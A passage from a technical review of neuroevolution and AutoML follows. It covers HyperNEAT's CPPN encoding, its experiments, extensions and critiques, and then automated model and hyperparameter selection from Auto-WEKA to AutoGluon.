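3. If the size of $w$ is 0.2 or less, the program leaves the connection out. Otherwise it rescales $w$ to a size between 0 and 3 and keeps the sign.
4. The program runs the finished network on the task and calculates its fitness.
5. NEAT selects among the CPPNs by fitness, produces a new generation by mutation and crossover, and returns to step 2.

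The thresholds in step 3 come from the 2007 experiment. Because the program leaves out weak connections, the CPPN determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are. The substrate's weights come straight from the CPPN and stay fixed while the network does its task, so the method has no inner training loop. NEAT evolves the CPPN through mutation and selection, and a fitness function written by a person scores the result.

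The patterns from the previous section now appear in the wiring. A Gaussian of $x_1$ gives neurons on the left and right of the sheet matching connections. A function of the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is even more useful, because it depends only on how far apart two neurons are and in which direction. Every neuron away from the edges then has the same connections to its surroundings. In the checkers example, evolution therefore has to discover the relationship between neighbouring squares only once.

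### Re-querying with more neurons

A CPPN is a formula, so it gives a value for any pair of positions, including positions that no neuron occupied during evolution. After a run, a researcher can place more neurons in the same space and query the CPPN again to get a larger network.

A small case shows what happens. Take two rows of neurons, each on a line from −1 to 1, with possible connections from every neuron in the first row to every neuron in the second. The CPPN subtracts one coordinate from the other and applies a Gaussian:

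$$w = \exp\!\big(-4(x_1 - x_2)^2\big)$$

With three neurons per row, at −1, 0 and 1, two neurons at the same position get $w = 1$. Neurons one unit apart get 0.02, below the threshold of 0.2, so only the three same-position connections remain. With five neurons per row, the spacing is 0.5 and direct neighbours get $w = 0.37$, which is above the threshold, so each neuron also connects to its neighbours.

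Suppose the rescaling is linear, taking 0.2 to 0 and 1 to 3. A connection between neurons at the same position then has weight 3, and one between neighbours in the five-neuron version has weight 0.63.

| Neurons per row | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Possible connections | 9 | 25 | 81 |
| Connections kept | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| Total weight into the middle neuron | 3.00 | 4.26 | 8.60 |
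| Total weight times spacing | 3.00 | 2.13 | 2.15 |

Re-querying preserves the weight between any two positions. The connection from 0 to 0 has weight 3 in all three versions, and 0 and 1 are never connected. However, the network's behaviour can still change. With three neurons per row, each output depends only on the input at its own position, but with five, an input active only at 0 also activates the outputs at −0.5 and 0.5.

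Extra neurons also raise the total signal. If every input is 1, the middle neuron receives 3 in the smallest version and 8.60 in the largest. Gauci and Stanley compensated for this by reducing the input values as the grid cells got smaller. Multiplying by the spacing does the same here, as the last row of the table shows. The correction works well from five neurons to nine, but the corrected total falls by almost a third from three to five because three neurons are too far apart to capture the width of the bell curve. Fitness on a coarse grid depends only on the CPPN's values at that grid's positions, so the values in between, which a finer grid uses, are untested.

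### Finding the larger of two squares

Gauci and Stanley tested HyperNEAT on a simple visual task. The network's input is a white 11×11 field containing two black squares, one three times as wide and tall as the other. Its output is a second 11×11 field, whose most active cell should mark the centre of the larger square. With 121 inputs and 121 outputs, the network has 14,641 possible connections.

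One good solution connects each input to the output at the same position and to the outputs around it. Suppose the small square covers one cell, the large one covers nine, and each input connects with weight 1 to the nine nearest outputs. The output at the centre of the large square then receives 9, because all nine cells of the square connect to it. An output at the large square's corner receives 4, and the output at the small square receives 1. The same wiring works wherever the squares are, so a function of distance can describe it. Many evolved networks used a "halo" of this kind, though others used different repeating patterns.

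Each evaluation had 75 trials. The small square appeared at 25 evenly spaced positions, and for each position the large square appeared once to the right, once below and once diagonally, wrapping around at the edges. Fitness depended on the squared distance between the correct cell and the most active one. The population had 100 members, a run lasted 300 generations, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

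The baseline was P-NEAT, a version of NEAT that evolved all 14,641 weights directly and never changed the layout. From generation 45, HyperNEAT was significantly more accurate on average. The researchers also tested the best network of each generation on every valid placement of the two squares, including placements that evolution had not used. HyperNEAT's networks did about as well on the full set as on the 75 trials, while P-NEAT's did significantly worse from generation 51.

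This comparison probably exaggerates the gap in accuracy. P-NEAT ran with the same settings as HyperNEAT, including an 80% chance for each connection to mutate in a new child. That rate changes about 19 connections at once in a CPPN with 24, but about 11,700 in P-NEAT's genome, which may well be too many for steady progress. As with AdamW and Lion, identical settings can favour one method over another. A run also tests only 30,000 candidates, about two for each of P-NEAT's weights. The difference in generalisation is easier to trust, because a direct encoding cannot apply what it learns at one position to another.

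Gauci and Stanley found that HyperNEAT's good CPPNs had 24 connections on average, while the substrates these CPPNs specified had 12,827, about 534 times as many. They counted a CPPN as good if its average error was below 0.25 in a field 2 units wide, which allowed an error of just over one cell.

In one variant, the researchers gave the CPPN the differences between the coordinates as extra inputs, because distance matters in this task. This helped between generations 38 and 70, but the CPPNs without the extra inputs then caught up. Evolution could therefore find the useful differences itself, though it took longer.

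### From 14,641 connections to eight million

The researchers took CPPNs that had evolved on the 11×11 field and re-queried them at 33×33 and 55×55 without evolving them further. A 55×55 field has 9,150,625 possible connections. Good CPPNs kept about 8.3 million of them and performed as well as they had at 11×11, even though the new tests included positions that did not exist on the smaller grid. Gauci and Stanley knew of no larger working network that evolution had produced.

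The result is less impressive than the number of connections suggests, because the images had the same content at a higher resolution and the rule that solved the small version also solved the large one. The error measure was also relative to the width of the field, so an error of one cell at 11×11 counts the same as an error of about five cells at 55×55. Equal scores therefore do not mean that the larger network located the square to within one of its own smaller cells. The experiment shows that a regular solution can keep working after a large change in resolution, but not that HyperNEAT can find the many unrelated weights that a complicated task might need.

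A short description also doesn't make the large network quick to build. On two sheets of $N \times N$ neurons, the number of queries is $N^4$, so making the grid five times as fine multiplies it by 625. Gauci and Stanley report that a network of eight million connections took 3.2 minutes to create on a 2 GHz processor and 0.09 seconds to run on one image. Creating one for each of the 30,000 candidates in a run would take about 67 days. At the speed they measured, evolving at 11×11 takes roughly 0.3 seconds of queries per candidate, or about two and a half hours per run. Researchers can therefore search on the small grid and build the large network only once, by re-querying the evolved network at the higher resolution.

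### Food gathering and the role of geometry

In *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) added a food-gathering task to the visual one. They report that HyperNEAT worked on both, and that CPPNs let networks scale to new numbers of inputs and outputs without further evolution.

To see why such a task might suit the method, suppose a robot has eight food sensors evenly spaced around its body and eight outputs that each drive it in one direction. If the sensor and output for each direction have matching coordinates, a CPPN that connects matching positions will send the robot towards food. Querying the same CPPN for sixteen directions gives a robot that can steer more finely. This depends on the coordinates. If the designer placed the outputs in random order, the correct wiring would be an irregular list of pairs that a short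 formula would be unlikely to describe.

In the visual task, too, people supplied the geometry. They placed neighbouring cells next to each other, aligned the input and output sheets, and allowed connections only from input to output. HyperNEAT found a regular pattern within that arrangement but did not discover that the cells formed a grid. Later extensions let evolution choose the positions of some neurons.

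The 2007 and 2009 experiments also did not compare HyperNEAT with networks trained by gradient descent. For the visual task, an obvious candidate is the convolutional network, a 1980s design that applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. The halo described above needs only nine weights, fewer than the 24 connections of an average good CPPN. A convolutional network is built to apply the same local pattern everywhere, whereas HyperNEAT had to find this repetition through search and could also have found patterns that vary across the field. Whether that flexibility justifies the slower search depends on the task, and outperforming a direct encoding of 14,641 separate weights does not show that it does.

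## HyperNEAT after 2009: extensions, comparisons and limits

In the 2009 version of HyperNEAT, a person chose the position of every neuron, and the weights that the CPPN supplied stayed fixed while the network did its task. Two later extensions relaxed these restrictions. Researchers also measured how much the method depends on regularity in the task, and tried to combine it with gradient descent.

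### Adaptive HyperNEAT

A network with fixed weights and no memory always gives the same response to the same input. This is a problem for a robot that has to remember a location that changes. Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, had the CPPN give each connection a learning rule as well as a starting weight. The rule changes the weight during the task, according to the activity of the sending and receiving neurons.

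They compared three versions. In the plain Hebbian version, the CPPN has one extra output, the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, o_i o_j$$

The ABC version has four extra outputs, which set $\eta$ and three coefficients for each connection:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\, o_i o_j + B\, o_i + C\, o_j)$$

The iterated version uses the CPPN instead of a set formula to update weights. At every time step, the CPPN takes each connection's coordinates, its current weight and the activities of the two neurons it connects, and returns the change in weight.

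Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $C = -0.5$, and the receiving neuron's activity is 0.8. The ABC rule raises the weight by 0.04 if the sending neuron's activity is 1 and lowers it by 0.032 if that activity is 0.1. The plain rule raises the weight in both cases. When both activities are positive, it can move a weight in only one direction, which makes it hard to undo an earlier change.

The test was a T-shaped maze with a high reward in one arm and a low reward in the other. The agent made 100 trips in a row, and the rewards swapped places after about 50, so it had to remember where it had last found the high one. Its network had three distance sensors, an input for the colour of the reward, three outputs for steering and no hidden neurons. A high reward scored 1, a low one scored 0.2, and a crash subtracted 0.4. Risi and Stanley considered the task solved when the total reached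 395 over 400 trips, which allows at most six visits to the wrong arm.

The ABC version solved the task after 141 generations on average and the iterated version after 89, a difference that was not significant over 20 runs. The plain version never solved it. A harder variant had four colours, whose input values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 stood for low, high, low and high rewards. No single cut-off separates the high rewards from the low ones, and a network without hidden neurons can only apply a cut-off, so the learning rule had to make the distinction. The iterated version succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 367 generations on average. The ABC version failed, though Risi and Stanley acknowledge that it might have succeeded with hidden neurons.

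The iterated version's flexibility requires a lot of computation. With a CPPN of 24 connections, updating a network of 10,000 connections takes roughly 240,000 extra multiplications per time step. The maze network was also tiny, so the experiment doesn't show whether a CPPN can lay out useful learning rules across a large network, which was the reason for encoding the rules indirectly. Evolution shaped how these networks learned, but it didn't change NEAT or the fitness function, which people had written.

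### ES-HyperNEAT

In 2012 the same two researchers introduced evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, or ES-HyperNEAT, which also decides where the hidden neurons go. It works out their positions from the CPPN's own pattern of weights:

1. The program fixes one end of a connection, for example at an input neuron. The CPPN then gives a weight for every possible position of the other end, which amounts to a picture.
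2. The program divides the picture into four squares and measures how much the weights vary between them.
3. Where they vary a lot, it divides the squares again. Where they hardly vary, it stops.
4. It places hidden neurons according to this division, so that detailed regions get more of them, and repeats the process from the new neurons.

If the weights in four neighbouring squares are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their variance is 0.16 and the program samples that area at a finer resolution. If all four are 0.5, the variance is zero and extra neurons there would only duplicate each other. A person still has to place the inputs and outputs, so the method still relies on the designer's knowledge of the task's geometry.

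The researchers demonstrated ES-HyperNEAT on a set of robot tasks, maze navigation and a small visual task with separate left and right halves. The search for positions becomes slow when it needs fine detail, because each further level of division can quadruple the number of squares. Eight levels can give 65,536 squares for a single starting neuron. *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution* (2026) identifies this step-by-step division as the method's bottleneck.

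### How regular a task has to be

The visual task from 2007 was almost perfectly regular, because the same wiring worked at every position. Clune, Stanley and colleagues varied the regularity of three tasks in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011) and compared HyperNEAT with direct encodings. Their main baseline was FT-NEAT, a direct encoding with a fixed layout, like the P-NEAT baseline of 2007.

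In the simplest task, evolution had to reproduce the 81 weights of a given network. The researchers made the target more regular by giving more of its weights the same value. After 1,000 generations, HyperNEAT beat FT-NEAT only when all the weights were equal. The two methods tied when 90% of the weights were equal, and FT-NEAT won at every lower level. At 90%, HyperNEAT set all the weights to the common value within a few generations, but hundreds of generations later it still hadn't corrected the exceptions. This task favours a direct encoding such as FT-NEAT, because the best value of each weight doesn't depend on the others.

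In the second task, a network had to copy each of its 49 inputs to a particular output, which requires 49 active connections out of 2,401. HyperNEAT outperformed FT-NEAT at every level of regularity, even when the outputs were chosen at random, because every input still needed one active connection and 48 inactive ones. When the researchers reduced this repetition by shrinking the grid, FT-NEAT overtook HyperNEAT on the smallest grids.

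The third task was to make a simulated four-legged robot run as far as possible in six seconds. The network had 800 connections, and its outputs set the angles of 12 joints. To make the robot less regular, the researchers gave some joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. They ran each method 50 times at each level of irregularity, with 150 candidates over 1,000 generations.

When no joints were faulty, all of HyperNEAT's best gaits were coordinated. The robot usually bounded with all four legs together, or moved three together and one in the opposite phase, like a gallop. Most gaits from FT-NEAT and ordinary NEAT were erratic. When the researchers removed the time limit, HyperNEAT's robots typically kept going past six seconds, while the others fell sooner. Earlier researchers had often needed to evolve a controller for one leg and copy it to the rest, but HyperNEAT produced the repetition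 without this step.

HyperNEAT did depend on coordinates, however. When the researchers changed the order of the legs on the substrate, evolution tended to group whichever legs were next to each other. In a related experiment, HyperNEAT performed significantly worse when the inputs and outputs had random positions.

### A hybrid of indirect and direct encoding

A change to one CPPN weight usually alters many of the substrate's weights, so HyperNEAT has trouble correcting a single connection. Clune and colleagues' remedy was HybrID. It runs HyperNEAT first, then turns every weight of the resulting networks into a separate gene and continues with FT-NEAT. On the robot task, the results were:

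| Faulty joints | HyperNEAT against the direct encodings | HybrID's gain over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Better than both | 5% (not significant) |
| 1 | Better than both | 10% (not significant) |
| 4 | No significant lead over both | 27% |
| 8 | Worse than FT-NEAT | 64% |
| 12 | Worse than NEAT | 44% |

HybrID also beat both direct encodings at every level, so the regular pattern from the first phase was useful even when all 12 joints were faulty. In the networks the researchers examined, the second phase kept the overall pattern and adjusted individual weights. However, this phase again needs one gene per connection, which Clune and colleagues expected to become a problem in larger networks. They suggested that learning during the network's lifetime might fine-tune the weights instead.

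In *Improving HybrID*, Helms and Clune revisited how best to combine the two encodings. They argue that most real-world problems are mostly regular with some irregularities, and that HyperNEAT alone struggles with such problems. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots* (2013) extended the gait work from simulation to QuadraTot, a four-legged robot made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts.

### Atari games

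*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) tested HyperNEAT on 61 video games and compared it with NEAT, CMA-ES and conventional neuroevolution, which evolves the weights of a fixed layout by mutation and crossover. Each method evolved a separate network for each game, with 100 candidates over 150 generations.

The networks received one of three kinds of input. The first was a set of maps locating each type of object, which people had prepared by cutting out images of the objects. The second was the screen itself, reduced to 16×21 points and eight colours. The third was random noise unrelated to the game. The games always started and responded in the same way, so a network could score with noise by memorising a sequence of moves.

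The table shows average scores in standard deviations above or below the mean. A dash marks a combination that would have taken too much computing time.

| Input | HyperNEAT | NEAT | CMA-ES | Conventional neuroevolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Screen | −0.46 | – | – | – |
| Noise | −0.78 | 0.09 | – | −0.12 |

With object maps, NEAT and HyperNEAT did not differ significantly. Only HyperNEAT could take the screen as input, because the network then had more than 900,000 weights, too many for crossover to be practical with a separate gene for each. This is an advantage of a small genome. But HyperNEAT did not score significantly better with the screen than with noise, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the networks were using the screen.

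Both NEAT with object maps and HyperNEAT with the screen outscored SARSA(λ), an established method of learning from rewards, on the 55 games they shared. The evolved networks played 15,000 episodes per game and SARSA(λ) played 5,000, and the comparison included no deep networks trained by gradient descent. Evolution also beat the best recorded human scores in three games, but it did so with conventional neuroevolution, the simplest of the four methods. In one of them, Kung Fu Master, the evolved player sat still and hit enemies as they arrived, so such scores may depend more on the games than on the encoding.

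### The 2013 critique

By 2013, HyperNEAT had done well on several standard tasks, but van den Berg and Whiteson argued in *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT* that these tasks were easy. They looked for the smallest CPPN that could solve each task and found that none needed more than one hidden node. The required patterns were trivial, even if the resulting networks were large. When they made the tasks harder, HyperNEAT failed on every variant that required a more complex solution.

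Van den Berg and Whiteson attributed this to fracture, which means that the right action changes abruptly when the situation changes slightly. NEAT already had difficulty with fractured problems, and they found evidence that HyperNEAT has more. Abrupt changes are hard for a small CPPN to produce. Suppose the weights of eight connections in a row should have the signs +, +, −, +, −, −, −, +. The CPPN's output then has to change sign four times at uneven intervals. A single sine wave changes sign at even intervals, so the CPPN needs several functions in the right combination, and a mutation that corrects one sign may well make another wrong.

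Van den Berg and Whiteson regard irregularity as an extreme form of fracture and conclude that HyperNEAT's limits are more severe than the experiments on regularity had suggested. Even a task with plenty of structure can be too complicated for HyperNEAT if describing that structure takes more than a very small CPPN.

Stanley and several co-workers disputed this in a technical report, arguing that CPPNs can encode fracture effectively. Some support comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve CPPN pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. Some of the pictures look complex and natural, which shows that a CPPN can represent complicated patterns. But visitors were free to follow whatever looked promising, so the pictures do not show that NEAT will find the pattern a task needs when a fixed fitness function guides the search.

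*Hyperneat* (2014), a review of the method's first five years, credits it with encoding large networks compactly, changing their resolution after evolution and using the geometry of a problem. These strengths are compatible with the critique, since a simple pattern can also fill a large network. The proposed remedies either add a second process that adjusts individual weights, as HybrID does, or give the CPPN more initial structure. HyperNEAT-LEO, for example, gives the CPPN a separate output that determines whether a connection exists, and starts that output with a bias towards short connections.

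### Adding gradient descent

Gradient descent can adjust every weight separately, so it is an obvious candidate for the second process. Verbancsics and Harguess (2013) tried this in *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning*, using MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. HyperNEAT supplied the weights of the early layers, gradient descent trained the last layers, and the trained network's accuracy contributed to the CPPN's fitness. They tested this with ordinary layers and with LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s.

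| Layout | HyperNEAT alone | HyperNEAT with gradient-trained last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 23.9% | 58.4% |
| Convolutional layers | 27.7% | 92.1% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. HyperNEAT alone evolved on 300 images per run, while the final gradient training in the second column used all 60,000 training images, so the columns are not directly comparable. Verbancsics and Harguess also did not train the last layers on top of random convolutional weights, so it is unclear how much of the 92.1% accuracy came from evolution. Gradient descent alone had already brought LeNet-5 to an error of 0.8%, about a tenth of the hybrid's 7.9%.

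The convolutional layout helped a great deal, but people had designed it. In *Evolving Indirectly Encoded Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Tetris With Low-Level Features*, Schrum (2018) likewise found that HyperNEAT did better with convolutional networks than with fully connected ones.

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2016), in *Convolution by Evolution*, asked whether a CPPN could discover such a layout. Instead of training the large network's weights, they trained the CPPN's. They called their version a differentiable pattern-producing network (DPPN). If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the large network and $w$ for those of the DPPN, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ is

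$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w}$$

Suppose raising one DPPN weight by a small amount raises one large-network weight by the same amount and another by half as much. If the loss has a gradient of −2 for the first large-network weight and +1 for the second, the gradient for the DPPN weight is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. Raising the DPPN weight slightly therefore lowers the loss, even though it moves the second large-network weight in the wrong direction.

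Evolution still chose the DPPN's layout. In the basic version, the program picked two DPPNs from a population of 50, trained each for 1,000 steps, and replaced the worse one with a mutated copy of the better, including its trained weights. On a test of reproducing one image of a digit, the average squared error was 0.021. It rose to 0.037 when the copy inherited the weights from before training, and to 0.079 without gradient training. The last version also did much less computation per candidate, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of gradients.

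In the main experiment, a network had to restore digits with 10% of their pixels blanked. It had 100 hidden neurons on a 10×10 grid and no convolutional structure. Most of its 157,684 weights could in principle have taken any pattern. The DPPN gave each hidden neuron a small blob of strong weights, and the blob moved smoothly across the image from one hidden neuron to the next. This is roughly what a convolutional network does by design. The weights were much less regular in an ordinary network trained directly.

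| | DPPN | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 191 | 157,684 |
| Loss on MNIST | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Loss on Omniglot | 0.121 | 0.121 |

Omniglot is a collection of characters from many alphabets, which neither network had seen in training. The abstract of *Convolution by Evolution* claims that DPPNs generalise better to it, but the two networks' losses on it are equal. Using the DPPN greatly reduced the number of trained weights but lost some accuracy on the original digits. People also supplied part of the solution by arranging the hidden neurons in a grid and giving the DPPN each neuron's distance from the centre. A small convolutional network that Fernando and colleagues designed by hand for the same task had 202 weights, about as many as the DPPN.

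### HyperNEAT in 2025 and 2026

The current research literature on HyperNEAT is small, and few recent papers compare it with modern gradient training. Some of this work aims to make it faster. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes EMR-HyperNEAT, which replaces the step-by-step division of ES-HyperNEAT with a dense grid that a GPU can evaluate in parallel. In the same paper, each neuron in the substrate can have its own activation function from a list of 18, whereas standard HyperNEAT uses the same one for all of them. *Investigating Hyperparameter Optimization and Transferability for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) automatically tunes ES-HyperNEAT's settings.

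HyperNEAT's results on MNIST remain far below those of gradient descent. *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution* reports that dividing the image among separately evolved networks raised ES-HyperNEAT's average accuracy from 20.95% to 43.07%. LeNet-5, trained with gradient descent, had reached 99.2% in 1998. The training budgets differ, but classifying digits requires many precise weights, and the large gap is consistent with earlier evidence that HyperNEAT is bad at finding such weights.

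HyperNEAT is better suited to small control tasks. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) used both methods to control a simulated soft drug-delivery catheter and found small but statistically significant differences between them. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) included HyperNEAT in a study of evolution and reinforcement learning, using the TensorNEAT software library. The researchers ran HyperNEAT with settings they had tuned for NEAT, so a poor score would not necessarily reflect its best performance.

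## Automatic choice of models and settings, from 2012

NEAT and HyperNEAT search for a network, but people still choose the search method, the population size and the mutation rates. Anyone who applies machine learning has to choose an algorithm and its settings, and AutoML began as an attempt to automate both choices. Most of this work concerns tables of data. Each row is an example, such as a loan applicant, and one column holds the answer to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid.

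### The joint selection problem

*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) treated the choice of model and the choice of settings as one search. It used WEKA, a free software package with 39 classifiers, which are algorithms that sort examples into classes. On one dataset, with default settings, the best classifier misclassified 4.9% of examples and the worst misclassified 99.2%. No classifier was a safe choice for every dataset, because each was at least 22% worse than the best on at least one.

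The problem is to find the algorithm $A$ and the settings $\lambda$ that together give the lowest average loss:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} = \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms, and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible settings for algorithm $j$. The sum describes cross-validation, which divides the training data into $k$ equal parts, or folds. The program trains the algorithm $k$ times, each time leaving out a different fold and measuring the loss on that fold. Every example is therefore used for validation once, but scoring each candidate takes $k$ training runs.

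Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as another setting, at the root of a tree of settings, which reduced the problem to ordinary hyperparameter optimisation. The settings of a decision tree, for example, matter only if the root setting selects a decision tree. Some of WEKA's classifiers combine up to five others, each with its own settings, and Auto-WEKA could also choose a method for discarding uninformative columns. The total was 786 settings. Even with at most ten values for each, there are more than $10^{47}$ combinations.

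### Random search

The simplest way to search such a space is to draw configurations at random. As the first section noted, about 60 draws give a 95% chance of testing at least one of the best 5%. The reason is that a single draw misses with probability 0.95, so the probability that 60 independent draws all miss is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

The calculation is the same for two settings or for 786. Aiming for the best 1% instead takes 299 draws.

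The guarantee is limited because "the best 5%" is relative to the search space. In a space of $10^{47}$ combinations, the best 5% includes $5 \times 10^{45}$ of them, and many may be far worse than the best one. The validation score also has to be accurate enough to distinguish the good draw from the other 59.

Random draws have an advantage over a regular grid when only some of the settings matter. A grid of three learning rates and three weight decays takes nine trials but tests only three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. If weight decay has little effect on performance, six of the grid's nine trials nearly duplicate the other three.

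### Bayesian optimisation

Random search makes no use of earlier results. Bayesian optimisation feeds them into a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the error of an untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. It works as follows:

1. The program trains and scores a few configurations.
2. It fits the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. It looks for the configuration that seems most worth trying, according to the surrogate.
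4. It trains and scores that configuration, and returns to step 2 until time runs out.

A common measure of what is worth trying is expected improvement. Let $c_{\min}$ be the lowest error so far. A new configuration with error $c$ improves on it by $c_{\min} - c$, or by nothing if $c$ is higher. If the surrogate's prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average improvement is

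$$\text{EI} = \sigma\,\big[\,u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\,\big], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $u$. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%:

| Candidate | Predicted error | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.54 points |
| B | 11% | 3 points | 0.76 points |
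| C | 11% | 0.5 points | 0.004 points |

The program tries B next. B will probably turn out worse than the current best, but its error could be as low as 6 or 7%, whereas A could bring only a small gain. The formula therefore balances refining good configurations against exploring unfamiliar ones.

Auto-WEKA came in two versions, one using SMAC and the other TPE, which have different surrogates. SMAC uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and takes the mean and spread of their predictions. It also picks every second configuration at random, in case the surrogate is misleading, and can drop a poor configuration after testing it on a single fold. TPE fits one distribution to the best 15% of past configurations and another to the rest, and prefers candidates that are likely under the first and unlikely under the second. TPE is still the default method of the tuning library Optuna.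 In *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write whole pipelines but still leave the settings to Optuna.

The surrogate becomes more accurate during a search, so later proposals are usually better than early ones. But each new dataset needs a new surrogate, trained from scratch. SMAC and TPE also have their own settings, which Thornton and colleagues left at their defaults. Tuning them would have required another outer loop with its own validation data.

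### Auto-WEKA's results

Thornton and colleagues tested Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets against two baselines. One used cross-validation to pick the best of the 39 classifiers at their default settings. The other ran a random search over the settings of WEKA's 27 basic classifiers, and took about 400 hours of processor time per dataset. Auto-WEKA took 120 hours, in four parallel runs of 30 hours each.

The SMAC version had a lower cross-validation error than the random search on 20 of the 21 datasets. Results on test data were closer. Auto-WEKA beat both baselines on 15 datasets, tied on 3 and lost on 3, but this count uses the better of the SMAC and TPE versions for each dataset, which a user could not know in advance. In the published test errors, SMAC alone beat both baselines on 12 datasets, tied on 3 and lost on 6. Some gains were large, such as on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, a set of small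 photographs, where SMAC lowered the error from 64.5% to 55.9%.

These results show that automatic selection could beat the methods a careful user of WEKA might have tried. They don't isolate the benefit of Bayesian optimisation, because Auto-WEKA, unlike the random search, could also combine classifiers and discard columns.

### Successive halving

Cross-validation makes every trial expensive, and many configurations perform badly from the start. Successive halving gives all of them a short trial, keeps the best, and gives the survivors more time. Despite the name, the fraction it keeps need not be a half. With 27 configurations and a third kept in each round, the schedule is:

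| Round | Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The four rounds take 108 epochs, whereas training all 27 configurations for 27 epochs each would take 729. If the survivors continue from their saved weights instead of restarting each round, the total drops to 81.

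The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones. They did not in the first section's two-weight network, where successive halving would have discarded the better learning rate, 0.05, after one step. A later method, Hyperband, reduces this risk by running several schedules, some with many configurations and short first trials and others with few configurations and long first trials.

### Population-based training

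Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes a network's settings during training, whereas successive halving keeps them fixed. Several copies of a network train in parallel with different settings, and the program compares their validation scores at intervals. It replaces the weights and settings of a copy that is doing badly with those of a better one, multiplies the settings by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. Fernando and colleagues' image networks inherited trained weights in a similar way.

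The search produces a trained network and a schedule of settings. A schedule is useful because a high learning rate often works best early in training and a low one later. If each copy of the network runs on its own machine, the search takes little longer than a single training run.

Like successive halving, the method can favour an early leader too soon. After one step in the two-weight network, it would overwrite the run at a learning rate of 0.05 with a copy of the run at 0.1, and might change the copy's rate to 0.08. After the next step, the copy would have a validation loss of 0.20 and the original leader 0.35, whereas the overwritten run would have reached 0.01.

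### auto-sklearn

In 2015, Matthias Feurer, Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced auto-sklearn, which applies SMAC to the algorithms in the Python library scikit-learn. Unlike Auto-WEKA, it starts each search with configurations that worked well on similar datasets. The researchers ran the search on 140 datasets beforehand and stored the best configuration for each, along with 38 numbers that describe the dataset, such as its number of rows and classes. Given a new dataset, auto-sklearn calculates the same numbers, finds the 25 most similar stored datasets, and tries their best configurations first. Bayesian optimisation then continues from those results.

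This carries over a list of promising starting points from one task to another, but not trained models or a better way of searching. A user's run adds nothing to the stored list, so auto-sklearn helps no more with the thousandth table than with the first. The list grows only if the developers repeat the preparation with more datasets.

auto-sklearn also combines the models that the search has already trained, instead of keeping only the best one. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the average prediction on validation data. The same model can enter several times. Suppose the right answer is 10, model A predicts 12 and model B predicts 9. The program first takes B, with an error of 1. Adding A gives an average of 10.5, and adding B again gives 10. In practice, the program calculates the error over all validation examples, so the match is never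 this exact, but models with different mistakes still partly cancel each other out.

The researchers first tested auto-sklearn, without its stored starting points or ensemble, against Auto-WEKA. On Auto-WEKA's 21 datasets, auto-sklearn was significantly better on 6, tied on 12 and worse on 3. They then tested the two additions on the 140 datasets, hiding each dataset's own stored result, and both improved the average ranking.

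### AutoGluon

AutoGluon, which Amazon released around the start of 2020, relies far more on combining models than on tuning them. It trains each algorithm on a fixed list several times, using good default settings and different folds of the data. It then passes these models' predictions to a second layer of models as extra input columns, and combines the results with the same ensemble method as auto-sklearn.

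The AutoML Benchmark (2024), by Gijsbers and colleagues, compared nine AutoML systems on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks, and AutoGluon had the best average rank. The choice of datasets weakens this evidence somewhat. For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues checked datasets from earlier benchmarks for duplicates, artificial data and other faults, and only 15 of the AutoML Benchmark's 104 datasets met their criteria.

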